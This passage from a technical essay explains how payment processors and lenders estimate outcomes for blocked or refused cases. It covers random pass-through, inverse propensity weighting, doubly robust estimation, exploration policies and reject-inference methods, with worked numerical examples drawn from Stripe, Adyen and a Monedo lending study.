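In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk, Manapat explains why Stripe adopted this method. In his account, Stripe finished a fraud model at the end of 2013. It trained the model on payments from January to September and tested it on October's, leaving out November and December because many of their disputes had not arrived yet. The results looked good, so Stripe began blocking payments with a score above 50. A year later it repeated the procedure with the same features and algorithm, and the new model did much worse, both in the test and in use.

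Manapat accepts that fraudsters adapt, but he rejects adaptation as the reason for such a large drop. The first model had spent a year blocking payments, so the second learned from data that lacked most of the fraud the first one caught. The test data lacked it too, which made the test harder because the remaining frauds looked fairly ordinary. Manapat gives no figures that would separate the effect of the training data from that of the harder test, or either from adaptation.

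He uses invented numbers to show how pass-through helps. Stripe receives a million payments, of which 100,000 score above 50. It lets a random 5% of those through and blocks the rest.

| | Score below 50 | Score above 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | 900,000 | 100,000 |
| Let through | 900,000 | 5,000 |
| Legitimate, among those let through | 890,000 | 1,000 |
| Fraudulent, among those let through | 10,000 | 4,000 |

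Of the 5,000 payments that scored above 50 and went through, 4,000 were fraudulent, so the model's precision is about 0.80. Each of the 5,000 represents 20 payments that scored above 50, so about 80,000 of those 100,000 payments were fraudulent. Adding the 10,000 frauds with low scores gives a total of about 90,000, so the model's recall is about 80,000/90,000, or 0.89.

Someone who forgot to multiply by 20 would calculate a recall of 4,000/14,000, or 0.29, and conclude that a good model was missing most of the fraud. The precision would still be right, because every payment in that calculation had the same chance of going through.

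The same correction applies to training. Without pass-through, the next model would learn from only 10,000 of the roughly 90,000 frauds. With pass-through but no correction, it would learn from 14,000, and fraud would make up 1.5% of its data instead of the true 9%. Stripe therefore weighted each released payment by 20 in both training and testing. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, another talk about Stripe's system, Senthil Nathan lists this problem among the three major ones the company faced in building it.

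### Inverse propensity weighting

The general method is *inverse propensity weighting*, which counts each observed case as one divided by its propensity. Let *e* be the chance that a payment went through, *A* = 1 if it did, and *Y* = 1 if it was fraudulent. Then:

estimated number of frauds = sum over all payments of *A* × *Y* / *e*

A fraud with a 5% chance of going through adds 20 to this sum one time in twenty and nothing the rest of the time, so on average it adds 1. For a rule that would block some set of payments *B*, the estimates are:

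precision = (sum of *A* × *Y* / *e* over *B*) / (sum of *A* / *e* over *B*)

recall = (sum of *A* × *Y* / *e* over *B*) / (sum of *A* × *Y* / *e* over all payments)

The rule doesn't have to be the one in force. Estimating how a decision rule would perform from data collected under a different rule is called *off-policy evaluation*. Manapat demonstrates it with four payments that went through while Stripe was blocking at 50:

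| Score | Chance of going through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 1 | Legitimate |
| 45 | 100% | 1 | Fraudulent |
| Above 50, at most 62 | 25% | 4 | Legitimate |
| 65 | 20% | 5 | Fraudulent |

With the cut-off at 50, the blocked payments have a total weight of 9. Fraud makes up 5 of that, so precision is 5/9, or 0.56. All the fraud has a total weight of 6, so recall is 5/6, or 0.83. With the cut-off at 62, only the last payment counts as blocked. Precision rises to 1 and recall stays at 0.83, so the higher cut-off looks better.

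Four payments are too few to justify that change. Manapat recommends measuring the uncertainty by *bootstrapping*, which here means drawing a sample of four rows from the table at random, allowing repeats, recalculating the estimates, and doing this perhaps a thousand times. About a third of these samples leave out the payment that scored 65, and recall for the cut-off of 62 is then zero or impossible to calculate. With millions of rows, the estimates would normally vary much less.

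The weights are valid because the operator chose the payments at random. Outcomes are then missing at random in the statistical sense, even if unrecorded facts distinguish thieves from honest customers. This no longer holds if an analyst cancels the releases that look worst, because nobody knows the probability that a given payment survived the review. Stripe's procedure draws a random number for each payment, compares it with the propensity, and stores the score, the propensity, the original decision and the final one. A system built on a language model should also leave the draw to an ordinary program. If the model were told to make occasional exceptions, the operator wouldn't know how likely it was to make one.

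Manapat points out that the same released payments can be used to test any number of new models, whereas an ordinary experiment compares two. This advantage is limited for an agent such as SR-Fraud, which tests thousands of rules. If it had released 5% of the payments it blocked in the nine-week replay with Sonnet 4.6, it would have seen about 49 outcomes, or five to six a week. Those outcomes could reveal a badly wrong block rate within a few months, but they couldn't show which of 25 rules was at fault.

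An agent that has no outcomes for blocked cases may learn from past decisions instead. *Argo-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents that work with company data, includes a simulated delivery business whose risk engine had warned 308 couriers without deactivating them. The task was to find the ones who steal orders. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra labeled earlier couriers as thieves if the engine had deactivated them or staff had confirmed a theft. Its model ranked a courier labeled as a thief above one who wasn't 93% of the time, but much of this reflects agreement with the old engine. The agent described the labels as proxies in its note. The prompt had recommended them, so the test doesn't show that the agent would have chosen them unprompted.

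Pass-through also can't show what would happen if the operator stopped blocking. Manapat describes the goal as estimating the payments that would have arrived without any blocking, but the weights reconstruct only the attempts made while blocking was in force. Thieves would presumably try more often if everything got through.

### How many payments to let through

If *F* frauds would be blocked and each has a chance *p* of going through, the standard error of the estimated number is:

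√(*F* × (1 − *p*) / *p*)

With 80,000 blocked frauds and a 5% release rate, the standard error is about 1,200, or 1.5%. The estimate of recall is accurate to within about 0.15 percentage points, which is more accuracy than most decisions need, but the releases let 4,000 frauds through. Manapat imagines a risk team that allows $10,000 of deliberate fraud a month. At an assumed $50 per fraud, that covers 200 frauds, so the operator could release only 0.25% of its blocks. The standard error would rise to about 5,600, but recall would still be accurate to within about 0.7 points.

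Releasing a smaller share of blocked payments at random provides less evidence about narrow groups. If an operator blocks 2,000 payments from one country, releasing 5% of them gives it 100 outcomes, while releasing 0.25% gives it five. A false belief about a single country or type of customer could therefore survive even if the overall figures are accurate.

Stripe varied the release rate by score. Manapat argues that a payment scoring 51 could easily be legitimate, while one scoring 100 almost certainly isn't, so the company should spend its budget near the cut-off. In his sketch, the chance of release falls as the score rises, to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at the top.

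Such small chances of release can make the estimate very unreliable. Suppose 100 frauds have the highest scores and the operator releases each with a probability of 0.05%. About 95% of the time, none goes through and the estimate for this group is zero. When one does, it counts as 2,000 frauds. The standard error for the group is about 450, more than four times the number of frauds in it. Bootstrapping can't reveal this uncertainty when none goes through, because it only resamples payments that are in the data.

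When Stripe tracked precision and recall over a moving 90-day window, the figures jumped whenever a payment with a weight as high as 10,000 entered or left the window. Stripe technically had *overlap*, since every kind of payment had some chance of going through, but that chance was so small at the highest scores that the data provided little information about them.

How steeply the override rate should fall as the score rises depends on what the operator wants to count. If every fraud costs the same, a flat rate gives the most accurate count of frauds for a given loss. For counting false blocks, the best rate at each score is proportional to the square root of the ratio of legitimate to fraudulent payments at that score. For example, if half the payments just above the cut-off are legitimate but only 1% of those near the top are, the rate near the top should be about a tenth of the rate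 at the cut-off. Making the rate fall a thousandfold instead would prevent little more fraud and make the estimates much less stable.

### Combining released payments with a model's predictions

Outcomes for blocked payments are scarce, so an operator may want to predict the missing ones. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (Dudík, Langford and Li, 2011) compares three ways of estimating how well a new rule would do. Its main example is a website that shows a visitor one advertisement and never learns whether the visitor would have clicked on another.

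Let *x* be the facts about a case, *a* the action taken, *r* the resulting reward and *p* the chance of that action. The new rule would choose π(*x*), and *r̂*(*x*, *a*) is a model's prediction of the reward. The match *m* is 1 if the action taken is the one the new rule would choose, and 0 otherwise. Each method averages one quantity over all cases:

direct method: *r̂*(*x*, π(*x*))

inverse propensity weighting: *m* × *r* / *p*

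doubly robust: *r̂*(*x*, π(*x*)) + *m* × (*r* − *r̂*(*x*, *a*)) / *p*

The direct method relies entirely on the model, so it needs accurate predictions for the cases where the new rule would act differently. Inverse propensity weighting needs correct propensities. The *doubly robust* estimate starts from the model's predictions and corrects them with the errors the operator can observe. It is right on average if either the predictions or the propensities are right.

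To see the difference, suppose a model predicts that 76% of Manapat's 100,000 high-scoring payments are fraudulent when 80% are. Suppose also that a software fault lets only 4% of the payments through while the log records 5%.

| Estimated frauds among 100,000 payments | Propensity recorded correctly | Propensity recorded as 5%, really 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Direct method | 76,000 | 76,000 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 80,000 | 64,000 |
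| Doubly robust | 80,000 | 79,200 |

With the fault, 4,000 payments go through and 3,200 of them are fraudulent, 160 more than the model predicted. The doubly robust method multiplies this difference by 20 and adds the result to the model's estimate of 76,000, which gives 79,200. The model's estimate is 5% too low and the weights are 20% too low, but the combined estimate is only 1% too low because the method multiplies the two errors (5% of 20% is 1%). The combined error can still be large when both the model and the weights are badly wrong.

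The combination is also less noisy when the propensities are correct. In this example it cuts the standard error from about 1,200 to about 550, because the weights multiply only the model's errors instead of the whole outcome. Very small propensities can still cause large errors in the estimate. If the model gives a payment a 99% chance of fraud, and that payment has a one in 2,000 chance of being let through, then letting it through and finding it legitimate lowers the estimated number of frauds by almost 2,000.

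Dudík and colleagues tested the methods on nine public data sets, such as images of handwritten digits, by hiding all but one randomly chosen answer for each example. The direct method had by far the largest bias, and the doubly robust estimate was less noisy than weighting alone. But the propensities were known exactly and never fell below 1 in 26, whereas the cases with the highest fraud scores have a far smaller chance of being let through.

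There is also an objection to carrying the method over to lending. Every advertisement produces a click or no click, but a refused loan produces no repayment record, so there is no reward for the model to learn from. Kilbertus and colleagues deal with this by setting the lender's profit from a refusal to zero. Only approvals then need an estimate. If *c* is the share of loans that must be repaid for lending to be worthwhile, a repaid loan earns 1 − *c* and a default loses *c*. With *R* = 1 for repayment, and π(*x*) now the chance that a new rule would approve an applicant, its estimated profit is the average over all applicants of:

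π(*x*) × *A* × (*R* − *c*) / *e*

This works for the lender's own profit from the loan. It leaves out the harm to a rejected applicant who would have repaid, and any future business the lender loses by rejecting them, because both depend on the censored outcome.

The doubly robust method does not solve the problem of a strict cut-off either. When refused applicants had no chance of approval, there are no outcomes with which to correct the model, so the estimate for them is just the model's prediction.

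### Exploration as part of the lending rule

A lender can also make these exceptions permanently, to find better rules as well as measure the current one. Kilbertus and colleagues use FICO credit scores to show what happens without them. In their example, a new bank needs 70% of its loans repaid but doesn't know how repayment depends on the score. It lends to everyone above some starting score, fits a model to the results and uses the model to set its next rule. Even with a sample of 10,000 people for each starting score, the rule it learned was practically useless if it started at 650 or higher. With a lower starting score, the learned rule could be close to the best possible.

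Starting with a low cut-off is not a complete remedy, because any cut-off applied without exceptions leaves some applicants with no chance of a loan. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender that starts too strict can stay that way despite repeated retraining if its updates almost never approve anyone the previous rule would have refused. If each update has at most a 1% chance of approving such an applicant, the lender has at most about a 10% chance of reaching the best rule within ten rounds. Some common learning methods behave this way when they make no mistakes on the accepted applicants, because they change the rule only in response to errors. Methods that do make mistakes on those applicants might still loosen the rule by extrapolating.

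An *exploring policy*, their name for a rule that gives every kind of applicant some chance of approval, doesn't have to randomize every decision. A lender can approve all the applicants it is confident about and give the rest a small chance of approval. Approving every *n*th applicant instead of choosing at random would also work. A fixed schedule would be risky for payments, though, because a thief who worked it out could time an attempt to match.

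In learning theory this is a *bandit* problem, named after a gambler who must keep trying slot machines to learn which pays best. Suppose a lender earns $300 on a repaid loan and loses $700 on a default. It refuses 1,000 similar applicants a year because it thinks there is an 80% chance that only 60% of them would repay, and a 20% chance that 80% would. Making 50 test loans would lose $3,000 on average, so a lender that looks only at next month's profit would never make them. But if the lender made the test loans, and then lent to the whole group whenever more than 70% of them were repaid, it would gain about $14,000 a year on average, even allowing for misleading test results.

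Wei (2020), in *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem*, finds that the right amount of exploration depends on whether the lender discounts future profits. A lender that does should apply a threshold that tightens as it learns, and may eventually stop lending to a group. A lender maximizing long-run average profit should always leave some chance of approval. The analysis treats all applicants as alike, so it applies to decisions about a single group, not to a whole scoring model.

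*Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (2021) and its successor, *Adaptive Bounded Exploration and Intermediate Actions for Data Debiasing* (2025), propose that a lender accept some applicants below its cut-off but none below a lower limit. The lender updates both thresholds as it observes outcomes. This costs less than exploring at every score, and the earlier paper proves that it can correct mistaken estimates of how scores are distributed, assuming each distribution has a single peak. If a second group of good borrowers had scores far below the limit, the lender would never discover them.

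Methods designed for learning may be poor at measurement. The optimistic method of Pacchiano and colleagues, for example, finds mistaken refusals at little cost to the lender, but the applicants it picks aren't a random sample, and each applicant's probability of being picked is unknown. A lender that wants an accurate count of its mistaken refusals still needs to approve, at random, some applicants it would otherwise refuse. Those loans can also serve as a test set for other methods of estimating the outcomes of refused applicants.

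Applicants may change their behaviour while the lender is still learning. *Strategic Apple Tasting* (Harris, Podimata and Wu, 2023) combines this with the one-sided feedback studied in *Apple Tasting*. When applicants arrive at random, the method's total shortfall over *T* decisions grows roughly with √*T*, so the average shortfall per decision shrinks towards zero, roughly halving each time the number of applicants quadruples. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) studies a version in which the learner chooses which case to judge next. That might suit an investigator with a backlog, but a payment processor has to decide on each payment as it arrives.

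### Auditing cases that nobody flagged

For systems that investigate instead of blocking, the equivalent of pass-through is a random audit of cases the system classifies as innocent. The US tax authority's random audits, described earlier, work this way. The same weights apply, with *e* now the chance that a case is investigated.

Most offences are rare among unflagged cases, so random audits find few of them and give imprecise estimates. Suppose a bank has a million accounts. It investigates the 1,000 most suspicious and finds 300 launderers. It then audits 2,000 of the other 999,000 at random and finds two more. Each of those two stands for about 500 accounts, so the bank estimates that it missed 1,000 launderers and that its recall is 23%. But a count of two is compatible with anything from about 120 to 3,600 missed launderers, which puts recall between 8% and 71%.

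The bank could narrow the range by auditing more of the accounts that look moderately suspicious, as long as every account had some chance of being audited and the bank recorded that chance. Auditors may still fail to recognise laundering, and auditing more accounts doesn't correct that. Fraud teams can also use random audits to decide whether a system is reliable enough to act without an analyst, which is the subject of *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation* (2026).

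### Current practice

*Control traffic*, a guide for merchants from the Dutch payment company Adyen, describes a method much like Stripe's. Adyen selects a very small percentage of all payments at random and settles them regardless of what its risk system decides. It keeps these payments out of manual review, so analysts cannot undo the random selection. Merchants can look up the payments, see which rules would have blocked them, and check whether a dispute followed. Adyen calls the practice an industry standard.

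Adyen's sample excludes payments of €2,000 or more, payments from high-risk countries, payments that match a merchant's block or trust lists, and payments that follow several refusals in a row. These exclusions limit losses, but they also remove overlap where merchants may be strictest. Suppose a merchant blocks 1,000 payments a month and 600 come from countries on the high-risk list. Control traffic can measure false blocks only among the other 400, so it would never produce evidence against a mistaken rule about those countries.

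Patents also describe exempting random payments from fraud rules. *Software and methods for risk and fraud mitigation* covers processing randomly chosen transactions without the active rules, then checking what share each rule would have declined. *Automatic Control Group Generation* (2026), a patent application, would train a model on transactions inside and outside the control group and use its output to adjust the group. These adjustments could make the group more representative, but they could also change each payment's chance of selection, which the operator would then have to recalculate.

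Stripe now says in *Optimizing payments at scale* that it treats the response to a risky payment as a bandit problem and picks the response with the highest expected profit. Besides blocking or approving the payment, it can set a puzzle that filters out automated attacks, or ask the issuing bank to verify the customer through a check called 3DS. When a customer passes such a check, Stripe gets some evidence that the payment is legitimate without having to approve it unchecked. Failing is weaker evidence of fraud, because customers of many US banks often don't complete the 3DS check. Stripe also reports that it blocks fewer than 0.05% of legitimate payments, but doesn't explain how it estimated that figure.

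### Fraud that stays hidden after a payment goes through

Releasing a payment reveals a fraud only if someone reports it in time. Dhama illustrates this with a chain of three probabilities for card theft. A stolen-card payment has a 60% chance of getting past the fraud model, a 75% chance that the victim notices and reports it, and an 85% chance that the chargeback arrives before the operator trains its next model:

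0.60 × 0.75 × 0.85 = 0.38

In this illustrative example, the operator therefore has a correct label for 38% of these frauds. Letting every payment through would raise the first factor to 1 but the correctly labelled share to only 64%, leaving 36% of the frauds without a correct label.

The missing reports make a fraud model look worse than it is. Suppose an operator releases 1,000 transactions that its model would have blocked, and 800 are fraudulent. By Dhama's figures, chargebacks identify about 510 of them in time. The operator calculates a precision of 51% instead of 80% and believes that 490 of the blocks would have been mistaken, when the true number is 200. If it then loosens its rules, it lets through fraud that it was right to stop. Waiting longer recovers most of the late chargebacks but none of the unreported frauds. Recall is less affected because the missing reports reduce both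 the number of frauds the model appears to catch and the total number of frauds. These effects cancel out if victims report the frauds the model flagged and the frauds it missed equally often.

Other kinds of fraud follow different routes to a label. Dhama sorts more than 30 types into five classes:

| Class | Example | Source of the label | What a released payment reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft by an outsider | A purchase with a stolen card number | The victim's dispute | Usually the fraud, after a delay |
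| False dispute | A cardholder keeps a $500 purchase and denies making it | The dishonest cardholder | A false label of fraud |
| Delayed fraud | An invented person builds up a credit record, then disappears | The lender's write-off | Nothing during the build-up |
| Merchant fraud | A gambling site disguises deposits as electronics sales | The merchant's payment processor | Very little, since the customer has no complaint |
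| Authorised scam | A victim sends $5,000 to a romance scammer | The victim, if they realise and report it | Often nothing |

Random overrides fail most clearly on delayed fraud. In Dhama's example, criminals combine a real Social Security number with invented personal details and obtain a card with a $2,000 limit. For six months they make a few purchases of $30 to $80 a month and pay the balance in full, so the bank raises the limit to $15,000. In the seventh month they spend all of it in 72 hours and disappear. The bank writes off the debt about four months later. Every purchase in the first six months was legitimate, so randomly approving one that the system would have blocked would produce a correct label of "legitimate" but a misleading impression of the account. Dhama proposes looking instead for connections between accounts, such as details shared by members of a fraud ring.

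Merchant fraud is almost as well hidden. Dhama assumes that 12% of processors can detect the disguised gambling payments and that 35% of their findings arrive in time, so only about 4% of these payments get a label. For authorised scams, Dhama puts the reporting rate at about 25%, because many victims are ashamed or see no point in complaining. Dhama's conclusion that no model can detect such scams from payment data alone follows from assuming that the scam payments look just like ordinary ones.

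Dhama argues that operators should estimate the reporting rate separately for each class, since one average rate would be wrong for all of them. That advice seems sound even though the specific rates are invented. The classification excludes insider fraud and money laundering, where labels come from internal audits and compliance teams instead of disputes.

### Who pays for the exceptions

The operator can easily calculate the cost once it knows the average loss per fraud. In Manapat's example, if each fraud costs $50, a 5% release costs $200,000, minus any profit on the 1,000 legitimate sales it lets through. *Virtual Control Group* (2022) calls control groups expensive because they let bad activity into the system, and notes that product constraints or regulation often rule them out. Manual review is the usual alternative, but it takes staff time and produces noisy labels.

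Thieves can raise the cost by trying again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of release, a thief who tries a stolen card ten times has a 40% chance of getting at least one payment through. Repeated attempts also make the statistics less reliable, because ten payments by one thief are not independent evidence. Manapat recommends making one random choice for each checkout session, which keeps the thief's chance at 5% if the system recognises that the attempts belong together. Adyen's exclusion of payments after repeated refusals has a similar effect.

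A thief could profit even from single attempts if the release rate were high enough. Manapat says that stolen card numbers sell for about $5 to $20, and that a thief might resell goods for half their price. With $10 cards and a 5% release rate, a thief whom the system would otherwise always block breaks even on $400 purchases. For purchases just under a limit like Adyen's €2,000, the release rate would have to stay below about 1% to prevent a profit. Counting the thief's time and other expenses, which this calculation ignores, would allow a somewhat higher rate. Because thieves could profit from the experiment, an operator would want to keep the exact rate and the selection method secret, although merchants can reasonably expect to know that the experiment exists.

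Other people bear some of the losses. The merchant may have to return the money after shipping the goods, and the cardholder has to notice the charge and dispute it. If a quarter of victims never report a theft, as in Dhama's example, those victims bear the losses from the operator's experiment themselves. An operator could reduce this harm by contacting the cardholder soon after releasing a payment, which would also provide a faster and more complete label. Releasing a payment is much harder to justify when the operator suspects a scam, because the victim may lose savings and have little right to a refund.

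A loan approved at random can harm the person it was meant to help, because a borrower who defaults is left with a debt and a damaged credit record. Lenders can limit the damage by making the test loans small, but repayment of a $500 loan is weak evidence that the same person would repay $10,000.

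## What can be estimated when no refused case is let through?

Many lenders and payment companies have never let refused cases through at random, because they consider the losses too high or because nobody thought of it when the records were made. Without that experiment, any conclusion about refused cases depends on an assumption. One lender might assume that refused applicants behave like accepted ones with the same score. Another might assume that a different loan officer could easily have approved the same applicant. The data can sometimes contradict such an assumption, but they can't confirm it.

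### Guessing how refused applicants would have repaid

In reject inference, a lender assigns a likely outcome to each refused applicant, adds these applicants to its training data and refits its model. The crudest version labels them all as defaulters, which is the same mistake as recording every blocked payment as fraud.

*Hard cutoff augmentation* scores each refused applicant with a model trained on accepted applicants. The lender then records a default if the predicted risk is above a threshold and a repayment if it is below. Suppose the model gives 600 refused applicants a 30% risk and 400 a 60% risk, and the threshold is 50%. The lender records 600 repayments and 400 defaults. The total is close to the 420 defaults the model expects, but the next model will learn that the 600 carry no risk and that the 400 are certain to default. These labels contain no information beyond the old model's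 predictions, so the next model will repeat any mistakes in those predictions with more confidence.

*Parcelling* keeps the uncertainty by sorting refused applicants into bands by score and labelling a random share of each band as defaulters. The lender can set that share above the default rate of accepted applicants in the same band, to allow for whatever made an officer refuse these people. If accepted applicants in the 30% band do default at 30%, a lender that multiplies this rate by 1.5 would label 270 of the 600 refused applicants in that band as defaulters. The lender can't tell from its records whether 1.5 is right. A lender that leaves the rate at 30% assumes that outcomes are missing at random, and it repeats the old model's error if they aren't.

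The *Heckman model*, which the economist James Heckman published in 1979, tries to estimate that adjustment from the data. It fits one equation for approval and another for default. If *s* and *t* are scores calculated from the recorded features, then:

approved if *s* + *v* > 0  defaults if *t* + *u* > 0

Here *v* and *u* are unrecorded factors, assumed to follow bell curves with a correlation of ρ. If officers notice warning signs that aren't in the file, ρ is negative. Suppose officers approve half of a group of applicants with identical files, and 8.7% of those approved default. With ρ = −0.5, the model predicts that about 31% of the refused half would have defaulted. With ρ = 0, it predicts 8.7%, so it makes the same predictions, and the same errors, as a model trained only on accepted applicants. The lender can estimate ρ reliably only if it has recorded something that affects approval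 but not default. Otherwise the estimate depends on the bell-curve assumption.

*Self-learning* works in rounds. The lender trains a model on accepted applicants, uses it to label only the refused applicants it is most confident about, adds them to the data and trains again. But a model can be very confident about people unlike any in its training data. If it wrongly labels a few hundred of them as good borrowers in the first round, the second model learns from those labels as if they were correct and extends the mistake to similar applicants.

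### A test on loans approved at random

Kozodoi and colleagues could check these methods against real outcomes because the online lender Monedo had approved 1,967 loans at random. The data, on micro-loans in Spain, also include 39,579 accepted applications and 18,047 refused ones, with 2,409 features for each applicant. The study counts a borrower as bad after at least three months of missed payments. By that measure, 39% of the ordinary borrowers were bad, compared with 66% of those approved at random.

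The file can't contain everyone Monedo refused. Even if all 18,047 refused applicants had defaulted, the overall default rate would have been only 58%. Monedo historically accepted 20% to 40% of applicants. If it accepted 30%, the random loans imply that about 78% of refused applicants would have defaulted.

The study's own method, *bias-aware self-learning*, is meant to stop errors from spreading between rounds. It first discards the refused applicants who differ most from accepted ones, since predictions about them are least reliable, and those who are most similar, since they add little. Each round draws a random sample of the rest. A simple logistic regression labels the applicants with the highest predicted risk as bad and those with the lowest as good, assigning more bad labels than good because refused applicants default more often. A more powerful model made of decision trees is then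 trained on the enlarged data, and the rounds stop when that model no longer improves. Most of the benefit came from the initial filtering.

The table compares the resulting models on the random loans. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random bad borrower as riskier than a random good one. The last column is an average over approval rates from 20% to 40%, with the lender approving the safest-looking applicants first.

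| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans per 1,000 approved |
|---|---|---|
| Label all as bad | 0.668 | 314 |
| Heckman-type model for yes-or-no outcomes | 0.744 | 302 |
| Labels from credit bureau scores | 0.798 | 251 |
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 239 |
| Hard cutoff | 0.803 | 246 |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 240 |
| Heckman model in two steps | 0.803 | 238 |
| Reweight accepted applicants | 0.804 | 235 |
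| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 221 |

The established methods made almost no difference, and some made results worse. Bias-aware self-learning avoided 18 bad loans per 1,000, a modest gain that is uncertain for other lenders. At a 30% approval rate, each model's result is based on about 590 people, so its standard error is about 1.7 percentage points, roughly the size of the gain. Testing the models on the same people reduces this error somewhat when comparing them, but the study's 100 test runs all reuse the same 1,967 borrowers.

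The Heckman model probably did poorly because Monedo's approvals were fully automated, so few unrecorded factors affected them. In simulations, it outperformed bias-aware self-learning once staff overrode more than about a fifth of the scorecard's decisions. A bank whose officers often use their own judgement might therefore prefer the Heckman model.

To estimate profit, Kozodoi and colleagues assume an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest. If a share *d* of borrowers default and the lender loses a share *L* of what each of them owes, the return per dollar lent is:

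1.1733 × (1 − *d* × *L*) − 1

With *L* at 50%, bias-aware self-learning raises the return from 3.3 cents to 4.4 cents. By this formula, the study's reported gain of $2.97 per loan is the gain over reweighting, and the gain over ignoring refused applicants is about $3.90.

### Testing a model on guessed outcomes

Kozodoi and colleagues found more to gain from better testing than from better training. A lender that tests its models only on accepted applicants may pick the wrong one. In *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Katsas and colleagues (2019) trained models with many settings and ranked them by AUC, once on accepted applicants and once on a sample that included people the lender would normally refuse. The correlation between the rankings was 0.01, so the test on accepted applicants was useless for choosing a model. They proposed a measure called *kickout*,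 based on which known borrowers would lose their place once refused applicants joined the pool. A method scores well if it displaces borrowers who defaulted. This avoids guessing how refused applicants would have repaid, but it doesn't show whether those who gain a place would do any better than the borrowers they replace.

The later study's *Bayesian evaluation* does guess outcomes for refused applicants. For each one, the lender takes a default probability from its old scorecard and draws an outcome at random with that probability. It then calculates the new model's performance on accepted and refused applicants together, and repeats the draw and calculation until the average stabilizes.

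Suppose a new model would approve 1,000 people. The lender accepted 600 of them in the past, and 60 defaulted. It refused the other 400, whose default risk the old scorecard puts at 40%. Drawing their outcomes at random using that risk adds 160 defaults on average, so the estimated default rate is 22%, compared with 10% for the accepted applicants alone. If 60% of the refused group would really have defaulted, the true rate is 30%, and the estimate is much closer than the usual test's 10%. But if only 15% would have defaulted, the true rate is 12%, and the estimate makes a good model look bad. The estimate doesn't improve when a new model correctly finds good borrowers among the refused, because the draws assume the old scorecard's risk figures are correct.

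On Monedo's random loans, the old scores were accurate enough for Bayesian evaluation to work well. It cut the typical error in the estimated AUC from 0.123 with accepted applicants alone to 0.011, and the error in the estimated default rate from 3.6 percentage points to 1.3. Reweighting reduced the default-rate error only to 3.2 points, and an adapted doubly robust method raised it to 11.7. In a simulated lender that retrained 500 times on its own approvals, testing on accepted applicants alone predicted a default rate of 1.4% when the true rate was 21%. Bayesian evaluation roughly halved the error. It also did better than that test when Kozodoi and colleagues added heavy noise to the old scores, though random noise is less dangerous than a scorecard that is consistently wrong about one kind of applicant. Bayesian evaluation also needs accepted and refused applicants in the right proportion,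 which is a problem for a lender that has deleted many of its records of refused applicants.

Kozodoi and colleagues calculate profit for a hypothetical lender that uses each test to choose an approval rate between 10% and 50%. If the test underestimates defaults, the lender approves too many people. They estimate that Bayesian evaluation adds $29.27 per loan and describe this as a profit improvement of about 8%. But $29.27 is 7.8% of the average loan, so the 8% appears to be a share of the money lent. The $29.27 is also hard to reconcile with the study's statement that the gain is at most 5.67 cents per dollar, or about $21 per loan. The evidence that better testing is worth more than better training is fairly convincing, but the 8% is not a reliable estimate of how much more a lender would earn.

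### Comparing a model with a strict officer

A lender with several loan officers may be able to avoid guessing, because a lenient officer's approvals include people a strict one would have refused. *Contraction*, the method in *The Selective Labels Problem*, uses this difference. Suppose a lender assigns 1,000 applicants at random to each of two officers. The lenient one approves 900, of whom 90 default. The strict one approves 700, of whom 49 default. To see whether a model would do better than the strict officer at the same approval rate, the lender takes these steps:

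1. Take the lenient officer's 1,000 cases and set aside the 100 refusals.
2. Rank the 900 approved applicants by the model's predicted risk.
3. Remove the 200 riskiest, which leaves 700, as many as the strict officer approved.
4. Count the defaults among those 700 and divide by 1,000.

If 55 of the 200 removed applicants had defaulted, 35 defaults remain. The model's failure rate is then 3.5%, compared with 4.9% for the strict officer. In general, if the lenient officer approved *R* of *N* applicants, testing an approval rate of *r* means removing *R* − *rN* of those approved.

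The comparison is valid only if the officers see similar applicants. If the lenient officer works in a richer district, the comparison attributes the district's effect to the model. The method also can't test an approval rate above 90%, because no officer approved a larger share of applicants. It also needs many cases. The difference of 14 defaults has a standard error of about 9, so it could easily be due to chance. With 10,000 applicants per officer, the same rates would give a difference of 140 with a standard error of about 28, which would be hard to attribute to chance.

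A less obvious condition is that the model must largely agree with the lenient officer about whom to refuse. Suppose the model chose its own 700 from all 1,000 applicants and included 40 of the 100 people the officer refused. They would replace 40 of the people counted in step 4, of whom perhaps 4 defaulted. Nobody knows whether the 40 added applicants would have repaid, so the model's failure rate could be anything from 3.1% to 7.1%, and it might be worse than the strict officer's after all. Contraction measures how the lenient officer and the model perform together, with the officer screening out the worst cases first.

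D'Amour credits newer work by Ben-Michael and colleagues with clarifying and improving on heuristics of this kind, and with a demonstration in criminal justice.

### Officers as a natural experiment

Economists would call the assignment of officers an *instrument*, meaning something that changes who gets a loan but has no other connection with who repays. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) works out what a lender can learn from it. The officers must differ in how readily they approve similar applicants, the assignment must be unrelated to unrecorded facts about the applicant, and the officer must have no effect on repayment. The last condition can fail if lenient officers also grant larger loans or charge lower interest.

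Let *J* be the officer, with *A* (approval) and *Y* (default) as before. Under one further assumption, the default rate among all applicants with the same features is the ratio of two covariances:

P(*Y* = 1) = Cov(*A* × *Y*, *J*) / Cov(*A*, *J*)

With two officers, this is the difference in defaults divided by the difference in approvals. In the example above, if we treat the applicants as alike on paper, it is (9% − 4.9%) / (90% − 70%), or 20.5%.

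That answer is impossible because it implies 205 defaults among the lenient officer's 1,000 applicants. Only 90 of the approved applicants defaulted, so the other 115 defaults would have to come from the 100 who were refused. The formula fails because its extra assumption is false here. Put simply, it assumes that applicants on whom the officers disagree default at the same rate as applicants in general, but officers tend to disagree about borderline cases, which are usually riskier than average. Chen and colleagues themselves call the assumption too strong for many real settings.

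If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, the 20.5% is the default rate of the 200 borderline applicants whom only the lenient officer would approve. A lender could use it to decide whether to relax the strict officer's standards. It doesn't measure how often the 100 applicants whom both would refuse would default.

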